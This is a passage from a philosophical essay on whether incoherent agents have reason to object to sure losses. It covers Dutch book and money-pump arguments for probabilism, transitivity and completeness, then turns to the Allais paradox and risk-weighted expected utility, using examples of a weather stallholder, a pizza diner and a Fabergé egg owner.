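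She could probably recognise that she is giving one thing two values, just as a shopper could recognise the flaw in being willing to pay more for a left shoe and a right shoe than for the pair. She doesn't have to care about money, because the same thing would happen with tickets for any other prize, but she does have to mind the inconsistency. Armendt says that the norm against valuing one thing in two ways is not based on promoting one's goals, and he accepts that a big enough reward could make it sensible to stay inconsistent.

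Schick's objection applies here too, because the stallholder priced each ticket but never put a price of $1.20 on the pair. A second difficulty is that not every violation of the probability laws involves two valuations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard that anyone has proved it. That person breaks the law about necessary truths, at least on some versions of it, but may have only one opinion on the matter, and so could examine their valuations without finding a conflict.

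### A defect in the beliefs themselves

Christensen objects that Skyrms and Armendt misplace the flaw, because an inconsistency between prices is a flaw in preferences, and some combinations of beliefs seem wrong even without preferences. *Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of being more confident that somebody is over six feet tall than that they are over five feet tall. A creature with these levels of confidence would be making a mistake even if it wanted nothing.

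Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, also rejects the idea that a credence is only a tendency to choose certain bets, because credences explain much else. Low confidence can make an athlete perform badly, and growing confidence that there is a stranger in the house makes a person more afraid. The placebo effect depends on how confident patients are that they have taken real medicine. Christensen instead takes a credence of two-thirds to "sanction" a bet at two to one as fair, meaning that it justifies the person in regarding the bet as fair, not that it consists in a willingness to make the bet.

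Maher objected that this holds only if other things are equal, and that when they aren't, those other things may be the source of the trouble. For instance, a person who already has one roast duck has less use for a second, so two bets with ducks as prizes might each be fair but bad in combination. Christensen replied by restricting the argument to a "simple agent", who values every dollar equally and cares about nothing else. The restricted argument has four steps.

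1. If a simple agent's credences break the probability laws, some set of bets at the matching odds is certain to lose money.
2. The agent's credences sanction each of those bets as fair.
3. For a simple agent, a set of odds that allows a certain loss is defective.
4. If a simple agent's credences sanction a defective set of odds, the credences are defective too.

Nobody is a simple agent, but Christensen thinks that everyone with such credences has the defect, and that simple values only make it easier to see. The loss is a symptom of the defect, like a rash that helps a doctor identify an infection.

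The stallholder would recognise the defect by imagining that she cared only about money and noticing that her beliefs would then justify a set of bets that could not all be fair. She doesn't have to want money or to bet, but she does have to accept the fourth step, and Maher asked what supports it. A defender can't appeal to the addition law for probabilities, since that is what the argument is supposed to prove. Christensen answers that the step relies on a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which people might share without having any view about the addition law. He doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive.

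The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that beliefs justify bets only in combination with values. The simple agent's trouble might therefore come from how its beliefs and values combine, and the same beliefs might be harmless in someone who wanted other things. This reply seems right about the stallholder. The mistake about heights is obvious without any bets, so the bets add little there. The stallholder's mistake is less obvious, and the bets expose it only to someone who already agrees that beliefs must fit together as the fourth step requires.

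Christensen treats representation theorems the same way. He replaces the assumption that an agent's real credences are the ones in the representation with a norm. The norm is that an ideally rational agent prefers a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A if and only if it thinks B more probable. Most people would accept this norm without knowing any theory, unlike the expected utility rule. But it concerns only which of two things the agent finds more likely, and credences that are not probabilities can rank things in the same order as probabilities do, as Meacham and Weisberg's formula showed.

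### Losing under every interpretation

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015) makes the comparison with logic more exact. On a standard definition, a set of claims is consistent if some interpretation of its non-logical words makes all the claims true. "All pencils are fish" is false, but it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals, so a person who believes it is deluded but consistent. Someone who also believes that some pencil is not a fish is inconsistent, because no interpretation makes both claims true.

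Mahtani applies the same test to bets. An agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims in them. In her example, Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He pays 60 pence for a bet that returns one pound if the first claim is true, and 50 pence for the same bet on the second. He loses 10 pence whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean.

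This definition excludes some people whom a bookmaker could exploit but who don't seem incoherent, such as people who don't know their own credences perfectly. Charlotte, for example, has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker who knows her credences can pay her 80 pence for a bet in which she owes him a pound if her credence is 0.75, so she is sure to lose 20 pence. But the loss depends on what the word "credence" means, so by Mahtani's definition the bet doesn't show that Charlotte is incoherent.

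Like Alan, the stallholder fails Mahtani's test. She could recognise that her mistake has nothing to do with the weather, because no discovery about clouds, or even about what "rain" means, would make the two bets break even. She doesn't need to care about money to see this, since the loss only serves to classify her credences.

Still, the analogy with logic leaves out part of what makes inconsistency bad. If someone's beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, and most people already want to avoid false beliefs. But a credence of 0.6 in rain is neither true nor false. In Mahtani's definition, a losing bet takes the place of a false belief, and the stallholder may not mind a loss she will never suffer.

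### What she has to mind

Defenders of the consistency readings avoid the practical objections by not relying on the consequences of betting. The stallholder can't object that she will never meet a bookmaker, because they don't claim that she will. But if she asks why she should mind being inconsistent, they can't appeal to the 20 cents. They have to rely on her minding inconsistency itself, or show that there is reason to be coherent whether she minds or not.

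She could accept a more modest reason to check her credences without wanting to be coherent. She uses them to decide how much to spend on umbrellas and ice cream. If they lead her to value the same thing at both $1.20 and $1, at least one of those values is wrong for her purposes, and she doesn't know which of her other decisions depend on it. This reason holds even if no bookmaker is around, but it applies only to credences she acts on and matters only as much as the decisions do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the logical relations between beliefs are complicated, trying to remove every inconsistency would be hopeless for most people, and counterproductive.

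It also matters how she makes the repair. She could become coherent by having no opinion about the weather, but that would throw away whatever evidence she has. She could also change 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, or any other pair that adds up to 1, and no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her. She is better off here than the pizza diner, who could consult only their own tastes, because she can look at the forecast.

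## Does an agent with circular preferences have reason to object to losing money?

The pizza diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These are tastes, so there is no forecast to check. The usual objection to such circular preferences is that they cost the diner a penny. Most people would mind losing a penny for nothing, at least a little, but it isn't obvious that the diner lost it for nothing, because they agreed to every swap and thought each one an improvement.

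People can have circular preferences for fairly sensible reasons. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes a 1955 example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. In Gustafsson's retelling in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Mr. S. thinks a higher title is worth a small drop in pay, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays so much more. His department head charges him $25 for each move to a post he likes better, and there is always another such post.

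### What the trades assume

The diner made three trades.

| Gives up | Receives | Preference behind the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom and a penny | Pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom |
| Pineapple | Onion | Onion over pineapple |
| Onion | Mushroom | Mushroom over onion |

The argument needs five premises about the diner.

1. They prefer pineapple to mushroom by enough to pay a penny for it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* invites anyone with weaker tastes to imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down.
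2. They judge each trade as if it were the only one they would ever make. Decision theorists call this myopic choice.
3. Their preferences stay the same throughout, and earlier trades don't affect them. Someone who was tired of swapping might keep the onion slice.
4. The last mushroom slice is exactly as good to them as the first.
5. They prefer more money to less if everything else is equal.

Of the argument's assumptions, only the diner's preference for money makes the result a loss. The others explain how the diner moves through the whole circle of preferences. A reader commenting on the post *a confusion about preference orderings* notes that such assumptions matter most to people who think the argument is about real exploitation. Others, such as Skyrms when writing about Dutch books, see the mere possibility of exploitation as a sign of inconsistency.

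The fourth premise can fail when an agent counts what looks like one option as two. Levy discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, but prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could visit Rome. So "staying at home" is two options for him, and his preferences don't form a circle. The diner might similarly insist that a mushroom slice they could have had for free is a different dish from one they got for free.

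If people could count any difference between options as relevant, nobody's preferences would count as circular. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This rule keeps the axiom from becoming empty, but it may not persuade the diner. If they care how they got the slice, they have lost nothing by their own standards. The argument is meant for most diners, who don't care about this.

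### A diner who sees the offers coming

The original money pump fails if the diner knows all three offers in advance. They would see that accepting the onion slice would lead them to swap it for mushroom. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would pay the penny for pineapple, refuse the onion, and eat a slice they like better than the one they started with.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the offers. Suppose a waiter announces the following plan to the diner, who again has a mushroom slice.

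1. The diner can pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice, and the waiter will make no more offers.
2. If the diner refuses, he will offer to swap the mushroom slice for onion.
3. If the diner refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for pineapple, and then leave.

The diner reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the pineapple because they prefer it to mushroom. Refusing the onion would therefore leave them with pineapple, and they prefer onion, so they would take the onion. This means that refusing to pay the penny would leave them with onion. They prefer mushroom to onion, even at the cost of a penny, so they pay. Yet they could have had the same slice for nothing by refusing all three offers.

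A known weakness of this style of reasoning, called backward induction, is that it often requires people to trust their own good sense at points they could reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object to an earlier pump on these grounds. The waiter's plan avoids the problem because paying the penny ends the bargaining. If the diner could reach the last offer without making a mistake, they would then take the pineapple, which means that refusing the onion was a mistake after all. So a diner who makes no mistakes would accept the onion if offered it, and would pay the penny to avoid getting that far.

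The loss can also be large. If the diner's preferences stay the same despite small changes in the money attached to each slice, a longer version of the plan can lead them to pay more than a million dollars for the slice they already have.

Gustafsson agrees that paying is the sensible choice for someone with these preferences, but criticises the preferences themselves because they stop the diner from refusing every offer. The conclusion that they are irrational depends on two further principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept by refusing an exploiter's offers. The second is that preferences that would force you to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, since whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. With different sets of offers, the same method yields arguments for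 completeness, full transitivity and independence.

These principles may be right, but they don't yet give the diner a reason. Gustafsson says the argument doesn't aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, so a diner who wonders what they would gain by changing can set the second principle aside. The first is more promising because it is about paying, and the diner may well mind having paid. But they paid because they preferred having the slice and one penny less to having the onion they expected if they didn't pay, and we can ask why they should favour their objection to paying over that preference.

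### Why should the diner trust the last comparison?

Katja Grace asks this in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* (2021). Losing money for no reason is bad for an agent with a coherent utility function. It is less clearly bad for the diner, who lost the penny only because they thought each trade worthwhile. The loss is equivalent to losing some pizza that the diner likes, but also to a series of improvements in pizza. Grace asks why the diner should change their preferences because of the first equivalence and ignore the second.

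The conflict is easy to see when the trades are written as a chain, with "− 1¢" for having a penny less:

mushroom − 1¢ ≻ onion − 1¢ ≻ pineapple − 1¢ ≻ mushroom.

If preferences carried over from each link to the next, the diner would prefer the mushroom slice with a penny less to the mushroom slice alone. Asked directly, they say the opposite:

mushroom ≻ mushroom − 1¢.

The money-pump argument relies on the direct comparison. A diner who relied on the chain could report that the afternoon had gone well.

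Grace's main example uses apples and involves indifference instead of strict preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however much it has of each. It starts with $2, swaps the money for an apple, and then swaps the apple for $1:

$2 ∼ one apple ∼ $1.

The agent was indifferent to both swaps. If its indifferences are transitive, it is also indifferent between losing a dollar and keeping it. The same reasoning applies to losing ten dollars or a thousand, and to losing apples. The agent could sell four apples for $1 each, then spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each, so two apples are as good to it as four.

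Grace illustrates this with a graph that has apples on one axis and dollars on the other. A coherent agent's lines of indifference never cross, so it cannot get from a better position to a worse one by moving along a line. The apple trader has two sets of lines with different slopes, and by switching between them it can reach any point on the graph through steps it doesn't mind. The problem also affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth both one apple and two apples.

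An agent with circular preferences can value anything at any amount, including changes to itself. Suppose somebody offers to make it coherent, which would save it a dollar a week. The offer is an improvement by one chain of comparisons and worthless by another. The same is true of an offer to make it less coherent, at a cost of another dollar a week. The agent can approve of either offer as easily as disapprove, so its valuations give it no stronger reason to become more coherent than to become less so.

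Grace presents this as a puzzle, not a proof that the arguments fail. She points out that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She also wonders whether incoherence might stay within one area of an agent's preferences. A commenter suggests that it could if the agent refuses to trade between that area and others, as people do when they won't exchange something sacred for money. But the apple trader still can't work out from these observations which of its comparisons to believe.

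### Comparing the last slice with the first

The most direct reply is that the diner already prefers the first mushroom slice to the last, which is the same slice minus a penny. They don't need to work this out from their other preferences, just as they don't need to work out that they prefer onion to pineapple. Another commenter on Grace's post predicts that a person in a real money pump would soon compare "three steps ago versus now", notice that they were doing worse, and stop.

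The opposite conclusion, that the penny was well spent, follows from the diner's preferences only if we assume transitivity, the axiom those preferences violate. Someone with circular preferences can hardly rely on transitivity to show that they have lost nothing. The apple trader is in the same position. It may be indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2, and still take the $2 when offered a choice between the two sums.

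Grace's own comparison with logic supports this reply. In standard logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction. But a man who believes both that his train leaves at six and that it leaves at seven doesn't conclude that the moon is made of cheese. He stops drawing conclusions at some point, usually without noticing. Levy makes the related point that a person's rankings of pairs need not determine what they would prefer when all three options are available.

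Declining to chain one's preferences removes the argument that the loss was fine, but it doesn't explain why the direct comparison should count for more than the three preferences about toppings. The direct preference is itself part of a larger circle, and an unsympathetic diner could propose dropping that one instead.

This case is different because the diner ends up where they started with a penny less, and can't name anything about the final position that they like better. Each swap brought a topping they preferred to the one they gave up, but they no longer have the pineapple or the onion. If they want a slice of pizza and some money, and not a history of improvements, then the swaps have left them with nothing that makes up for the lost penny.

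Some diners care about the switching itself, as well as which slice they end up with. The same commenter imagines a person who finds it fun to keep the waiter switching slices for hours and thinks it worth a few dollars. Another person might think it proper to say yes whenever a waiter offers a change. Neither has lost anything they would rather have kept. As the commenter says, coherence in this sense applies to preferences about how things turn out, so people aren't incoherent just because they care about what they do along the way.

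For everyone else, the direct comparison does give a reason, which they can recognise without wanting to be coherent. But an agent has this reason only if it makes the comparison and is moved by it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, says that a possible loss will change an agent only if, among other conditions, the agent does not instead infer that losing money is good because it amounts to a set of good exchanges. An agent that did infer this, and had no separate opinion about ending up with less, would be strange, but the money pump by itself would give it no reason to object.

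### Lost time and uneaten pizza

An agent might not care about money, but the argument works with almost anything else the agent wants. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, and time is useful for nearly every goal.

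Endless swapping can even leave an agent worse off by the same preferences that cause it. The diner has circular preferences among the three toppings, but presumably prefers any of them to an empty plate. If they accept every free swap, they never eat. Paying for swaps has a similar effect. AI Impacts describes an agent that has circular preferences over apples, pears and quinces but prefers any of the fruits to nothing. If money can buy the fruits, an agent that spends money going in circles ends up with less fruit, whichever fruit it would have bought. So the diner can have reason to object to losing money even if they value it only for the pizza it can buy.

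In principle, Grace's chains apply here too. If enough pennies buy a slice, a long enough series of "improvements" leaves the diner with no slice. But a diner who was satisfied with that outcome would be odd, and wouldn't seem to want pizza in the ordinary sense.

The strength of this reason depends on how often the diner goes round the cycle of trades. Losing a single penny hardly justifies an afternoon's reflection. Carlsmith imagines someone who roughly estimates what their circular preferences will cost them and isn't concerned. If they want more money or influence, practising public speaking or going for a jog might help them more. Gustafsson's million-dollar pump doesn't change the estimate much, because few people expect to be offered those trades. The diner has to consider the odds when deciding whether fixing the preferences is worth the trouble, even though an observer can ignore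 them when judging whether the preferences are rational.

### What the diner would have to give up

The commenter who predicted that people would stop going in circles also gives a more general reason to stop. People can make a habit of noticing when two of their preferences conflict and preventing it, which lets them satisfy more of both.

The commenter's example, loosely based on one in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, is about a prize of plates. The winner can choose between:

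- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates that are merely OK

Many people would plausibly choose B over A, since it contains everything in A and more. They would also choose C over B and A over C, each time for the higher average quality. A winner who starts with A and pays 25 cents for each swap, first to B and then to C, has paid 50 cents to replace five lovely plates with five mediocre ones.

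The winner wanted a prettier collection and extra free plates before anybody mentioned coherence, and the trades have served neither want, so the winner can recognise a defect. They can also see a way to repair it. They could take B and throw away the ugly plates, which would leave them with a better set than C. This suggests giving up the preference for C over B, but the winner learns that by thinking about the plates, since losing 50 cents showed only that something was wrong.

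The pizza diner may have nothing similar to think about. Carlsmith warns against treating each preference in a circle as a small agent with its own goal to maximise. A preference for mushroom over onion might be just a disposition to choose mushroom when the alternative is onion, not a wish for as much mushroom as possible. In that case the diner can't find a compromise that better serves the goals behind the preferences, because there are no such goals.

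Losing the penny also doesn't show which preference the diner should give up, because any of the six rankings of the toppings would save it. Nor does losing time, since all six rankings would get the diner fed equally quickly. The diner could instead stop caring about money, which would remove the complaint but leave the preferences among toppings circular.

Carlsmith thinks this reveals a deeper problem with offering the diner an incentive to become coherent. The argument seems to be that they will get more of what they want if they do. But "more of what they want" has a clear meaning only once they have a consistent ranking, and they are still deciding which ranking to have. Each of the coherent diners they could become would be glad of the extra penny, but the present diner doesn't yet have any of those consistent rankings.

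This objection seems right about the choice between rankings, but it goes too far if it means the diner can't object to the loss given their current preferences. People whose preferences are incomplete or inconsistent still know they would rather have a slice and a penny than the slice alone. They can have good reason to avoid paying for trades that lead back to the slice they started with, even if they don't yet have any reason to favour onion.

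### Demski's imaginary money

The diner's complaint about the penny supports only one of the axioms. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), the sequel to his ranking of the axioms, Demski carried out his plan to support the others with the same kind of complaint. He was only partly right about which ones would be hard to support this way.

Demski's agent begins with preferences between propositions, as in Jeffrey's theory. Demski then asks it to imagine that there is also money, and a supply of contracts that each pay a set amount if a given proposition is true. He assumes that the agent prefers more money to less, that it would pay at least some tiny amount for anything it strictly prefers, and that enough money would outweigh any preference. He also assumes that the value it places on a contract doesn't depend on its other contracts or its cash. Because some agents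 might care infinitely more about one thing than another, Demski allows infinite and infinitely small amounts of money.

The agent then plays a game against a bookie, who gives it something to start with and offers it a series of exchanges. The agent can always keep what it has, but if it is indifferent, the bookie chooses for it. After the last exchange the bookie tests whether various propositions are true, and the contracts pay out.

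Demski says the agent has regret if it ends up no better off than if it had kept its starting position through the same tests. The regret is strict if it ends up worse off. Suppose the agent pays $10 for a contract that pays $1 if B is true. If B turns out to be true, the agent has lost $9, and it would have lost nothing by refusing. Some trades make a proposition true instead of giving the agent a bet on it, and these can change how the tests come out. The agent then has regret only if its result is no better than the worst result it might have had by refusing.

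A generalised Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that gives the agent regret however the tests turn out, and strict regret in at least one case. Demski proved that an agent who is safe from all such strategies must have transitive preferences and credences that obey the laws of probability. Its values must also satisfy

V(A or B) × P(A or B) = V(A) × P(A) + V(B) × P(B)

whenever A and B cannot both be true, where V is the value of a proposition and P its probability. This is the expected utility rule in Jeffrey's form. Demski also proved a converse. If an agent's preferences fit numbers of this kind, there is a way for it to answer the questions about money and contracts that leaves no opening for a generalised Dutch book.

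The result covers nearly all of expected utility theory except completeness and continuity. Demski builds completeness into the game, on the grounds that an agent has to choose something. He doesn't derive continuity, because the values and probabilities may be nonstandard, so some can be infinitely larger than others. An agent could pass his test and still care infinitely more about staying alive than about ten dollars.

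Demski's definition of regret settles Grace's question by stipulation. It compares the end of the game with the beginning and ignores how many improvements the agent thought it was making in between. The apple trader would have strict regret as soon as it was a dollar down. Demski doesn't argue that agents ought to judge the game this way. On why an agent should care about such arguments, he writes that he will make "little attempt to answer that here".

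Demski also admits that when an agent's answers about a hypothetical game lose it imaginary money, this doesn't directly show that anything is wrong with its real preferences, which it is supposed to revise as a result. He considers whether the argument might work better on an agent's designer. But he can't say why a designer should give these hypothetical games special attention either, and he suspects that an agent will find them convincing only to the extent that they resemble situations it believes in.

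His most helpful suggestion is that money might make coherence "contagious". If an agent cares about something that behaves like money, roughly independently of everything else it cares about, its steady preference for more of that thing helps it notice problems with its other preferences. This fits the diner, who is confused about toppings but clearly prefers more pennies to fewer. It would not help an agent without such a preference.

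Demski was also uneasy that his agent has to judge each offer as if it had forgotten the earlier ones. A diner who remembered starting with mushroom could keep the onion slice.

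## Can an agent avoid the loss and keep its preferences?

A diner who remembers starting with mushroom can save the penny by refusing the last swap, but that means turning down a topping they prefer to the one they have. Some people who violate completeness or independence can avoid a sure loss without changing any of their preferences, and perhaps without acting against any of them. If so, the threat of loss gives them a reason to choose carefully, but not yet a reason to satisfy the axiom they violate.

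### An egg and an album

Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found her long-lost wedding album. She has thought hard about the two and ranks neither above the other, even with a dollar added to one of them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. An indifferent person likes each option at least as much as the other, while a person with a gap likes neither at least as much as the other. With ∥ for a gap, the owner's preferences are:

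egg ≻ egg − $1

album ∥ egg

album ∥ egg − $1

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses this resistance to small changes to give completeness some practical content. If the smallest bonus always closed a gap, a person with gaps would behave just like an indifferent person and would be no easier to exploit. He also distinguishes a gap from a comparison that someone has not yet made. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the answers. The owner violates completeness because she has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

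A lot depends on whether the agent may leave gaps in her preferences. If she does, she violates completeness and cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, as Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. His arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that expected utility theory needs all rely on it, though he can argue against circular preferences without it.

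### The dealer's two offers

The dealer tells the owner his plan. First he will offer her the album for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up with the egg and a dollar less. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump, because the egg comes back slightly worse, or "soured".

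Unlike the waiter's plan for the pizza diner, this scheme doesn't force her to lose anything, because she can refuse either swap without acting against a preference. It is also a poor scheme for the dealer. If she stops after the first swap, the dealer will have traded an album for an egg, and may not have wanted to.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the risk. The agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once the owner has given up the egg for the album, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. She keeps the album, and she doesn't prefer the dealer's offer to it.

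Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. To force the owner to act against a preference, the rule would have to forbid an option because she likes it less than the egg, and leave her only with something she likes even less. By transitivity, she would then like everything still available less than the egg. But she would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

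The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something you strictly prefer. That also avoids the loss, but Thornley notes that it can make the agent miss out on gains. If a generous dealer would swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. Thornley's own rule restricts only options the agent has already turned down, so it permits the first swap, but the agent still has to look ahead to get the dollar.

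### A dealer she pays to go away

Gustafsson argues that the owner's preferences do force her to pay in a more elaborate scheme. The dealer announces four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

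The agent could refuse all four offers and keep the egg without paying anything. In Gustafsson's argument, she reasons backwards from the last offer and follows a rule of caution. Under this rule, she should not pass up something she can have now if continuing might leave her with a worse version of it and could not leave her with anything she prefers to it.

At the fourth offer she might choose either, because she has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. So she would take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, and could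 not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she pays the dollar.

Gustafsson defends the rule of caution by returning to the two-offer scheme. Making both swaps is irrational, because the owner knowingly ends up with the soured egg when she could have kept the unsoured one. He assumes that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be. It can't be the second swap, because whether a choice is rational depends only on what is still available, a principle he calls decision-tree separability, and the unsoured egg is gone. So the first swap must be irrational. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does afterwards, so the first swap is irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

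Thornley replies that an owner who uses his rule can refuse all four offers. If she has turned down the album, she won't later accept the album minus a dollar, so refusing the third offer carries no risk. She also wouldn't pay $2 after declining to pay $1.

A commenter on Thornley's essay also finds the rule of caution implausible in itself. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas, and you can either take a banana or go on to choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Gustafsson's rule requires you to take the first banana, however unlikely you are to pick the worse one later. Such a tiny risk could settle the choice if the apple and the banana were exactly tied, but they aren't. The commenter suggests treating a gap as uncertainty about which option is better, and working through each possibility. If the egg is better, the owner keeps it throughout. If the album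 is better, she takes it at the third offer. If they are equally good, she can do either. She doesn't have to pay the dealer in any of these cases.

### Does an option she turned down still matter?

Gustafsson discusses a policy much like Thornley's, which is to keep to a plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He grants that this never involves choosing against a preference. But he objects that the owner has no reason to keep to the plan when she reaches the fourth offer. She had planned to avoid ending up with the album minus a dollar because she could have had the album without paying. That option is now gone, and keeping to the plan because of it would be like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. So it wouldn't be irrational for her to depart from the plan.

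This may be true, but the owner only needs to be able to keep to the plan and to expect that she will, even if departing from it would not be irrational. When her preferences don't decide between two options, she has to choose some other way, and a rule that saves her money is at least as good as tossing a coin. She can follow the rule without believing that the lost album still matters.

Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain how she will settle such choices, and insists that caution applies to her too, since his argument uses no premise about what the agent believes. That is hard to accept from the agent's point of view. If she is rightly certain that she will never pay the fee, she loses nothing by refusing the earlier offers. If she is reasonably certain but turns out to be wrong, she has misjudged herself, and it isn't obvious that any single choice she made was irrational. His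 argument seems weakest where it assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice.

### What happens to someone who follows the rule

Thornley amended his rule after a commenter found a problem with it. Suppose someone refuses to sell a lottery ticket for $50 when it has an even chance of winning $200, and the ticket loses. A passer-by then offers $49 for it as a souvenir. The original rule forbids accepting, because $49 is less than the $50 they turned down. It also forbids keeping the ticket, which is now worthless. The amended rule applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. The commenter preferred a two-step procedure, in which the agent first rules out the options it should reject given its preferences, then uses the rule only to choose among those that remain.

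Another commenter pointed out that an agent using the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences had no gaps. If the owner turns down the album to keep her egg, she must later refuse the album minus a dollar, as if she preferred the egg to it. She can still choose either the egg or the album plus a dollar. But each choice limits her later choices a little more, and Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices she would have to act as if her preferences were complete. He adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

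An observer who identifies preferences with choices might then say that the owner had become coherent. She could instead say that she has a record of what she turned down, and that the record depends on the order in which the offers came. Another woman with the same tastes who met the same offers in a different order could end up acting on a different ranking, and neither woman would have discovered whether she likes the egg or the album more.

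A third commenter objected that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by paying it out. But an agent with a gap between an apple and a banana need not refuse to trade the apple for the banana plus $10,000. It might refuse the banana plus one dollar, much as a shop buys at one price and sells at a higher one. Refusing that trade is a loss only if the agent considers the banana at least as good as the apple, and an agent with a gap doesn't.

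The owner can therefore violate the completeness axiom without a loss, as long as she remembers what she has turned down and foresees the offers. She might still decide to rank the egg and the album, perhaps because keeping track of old offers is a nuisance, but that reason wouldn't help her decide which to rank higher.

### Allais's hundred tickets

Independence raises a harder problem, because people who break it may have to act against a preference to avoid a loss. Here are the original lotteries behind the Allais paradox, published in 1953. Somebody draws one ticket at random from a hundred, and the first choice is between these two lotteries:

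| Winning ticket | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 90 to 99 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million |

The second choice is between these two:

| Winning ticket | Lottery C | Lottery D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 to 99 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million |

Many people choose B, the certain million, and then C, the slightly smaller chance of a much bigger prize. But if you cover the row for tickets 1 to 89, the prizes in the two tables are identical. Within each table, the covered row is the same for both lotteries, so by Savage's sure-thing principle it shouldn't affect the choice, and someone who chooses B should also choose D.

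Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes the sure-thing principle as requiring separable preferences. An agent with separable preferences values what happens in some states of the world independently of what happens in the others. People who choose B and C don't do this. For them, a chance of getting nothing matters more when they could have a million for certain than when they will probably get nothing anyway.

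One could try to reconcile these choices with expected utility by counting disappointment or regret as part of the outcomes. Thoma replies that someone who cares only about the money in each outcome could still make the same two choices. It isn't obvious that this person pursues money badly.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows such choices. It starts with the utility of a lottery's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and lottery A gives a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million, including a 0.1 chance of $5 million. Its expected utility is 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09, but its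 risk-weighted value for the cautious person is 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so they would prefer a certain $1 million, which has a value of 1.

A: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901

B: 1

C: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

This person chooses B and C, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose A and C. In Buchak's theory, the two have the same ends and differ only in how they weigh risks when pursuing them.

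### Frieda and the delayed choice

The usual case against such preferences is that they cause trouble when choices come one after another. Thoma adapts an example from the economist Mark Machina in which an agent, Frieda, prefers B to A and C to D. Frieda learns whether the winning ticket is among the first 89 before she chooses. If it is, she has no choice to make, and gets $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

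At that point the two problems are identical, and Frieda prefers the certain million in both. In the first problem this gives her lottery B, as she wanted. But in the second it gives her D, although she would have chosen C before the draw.

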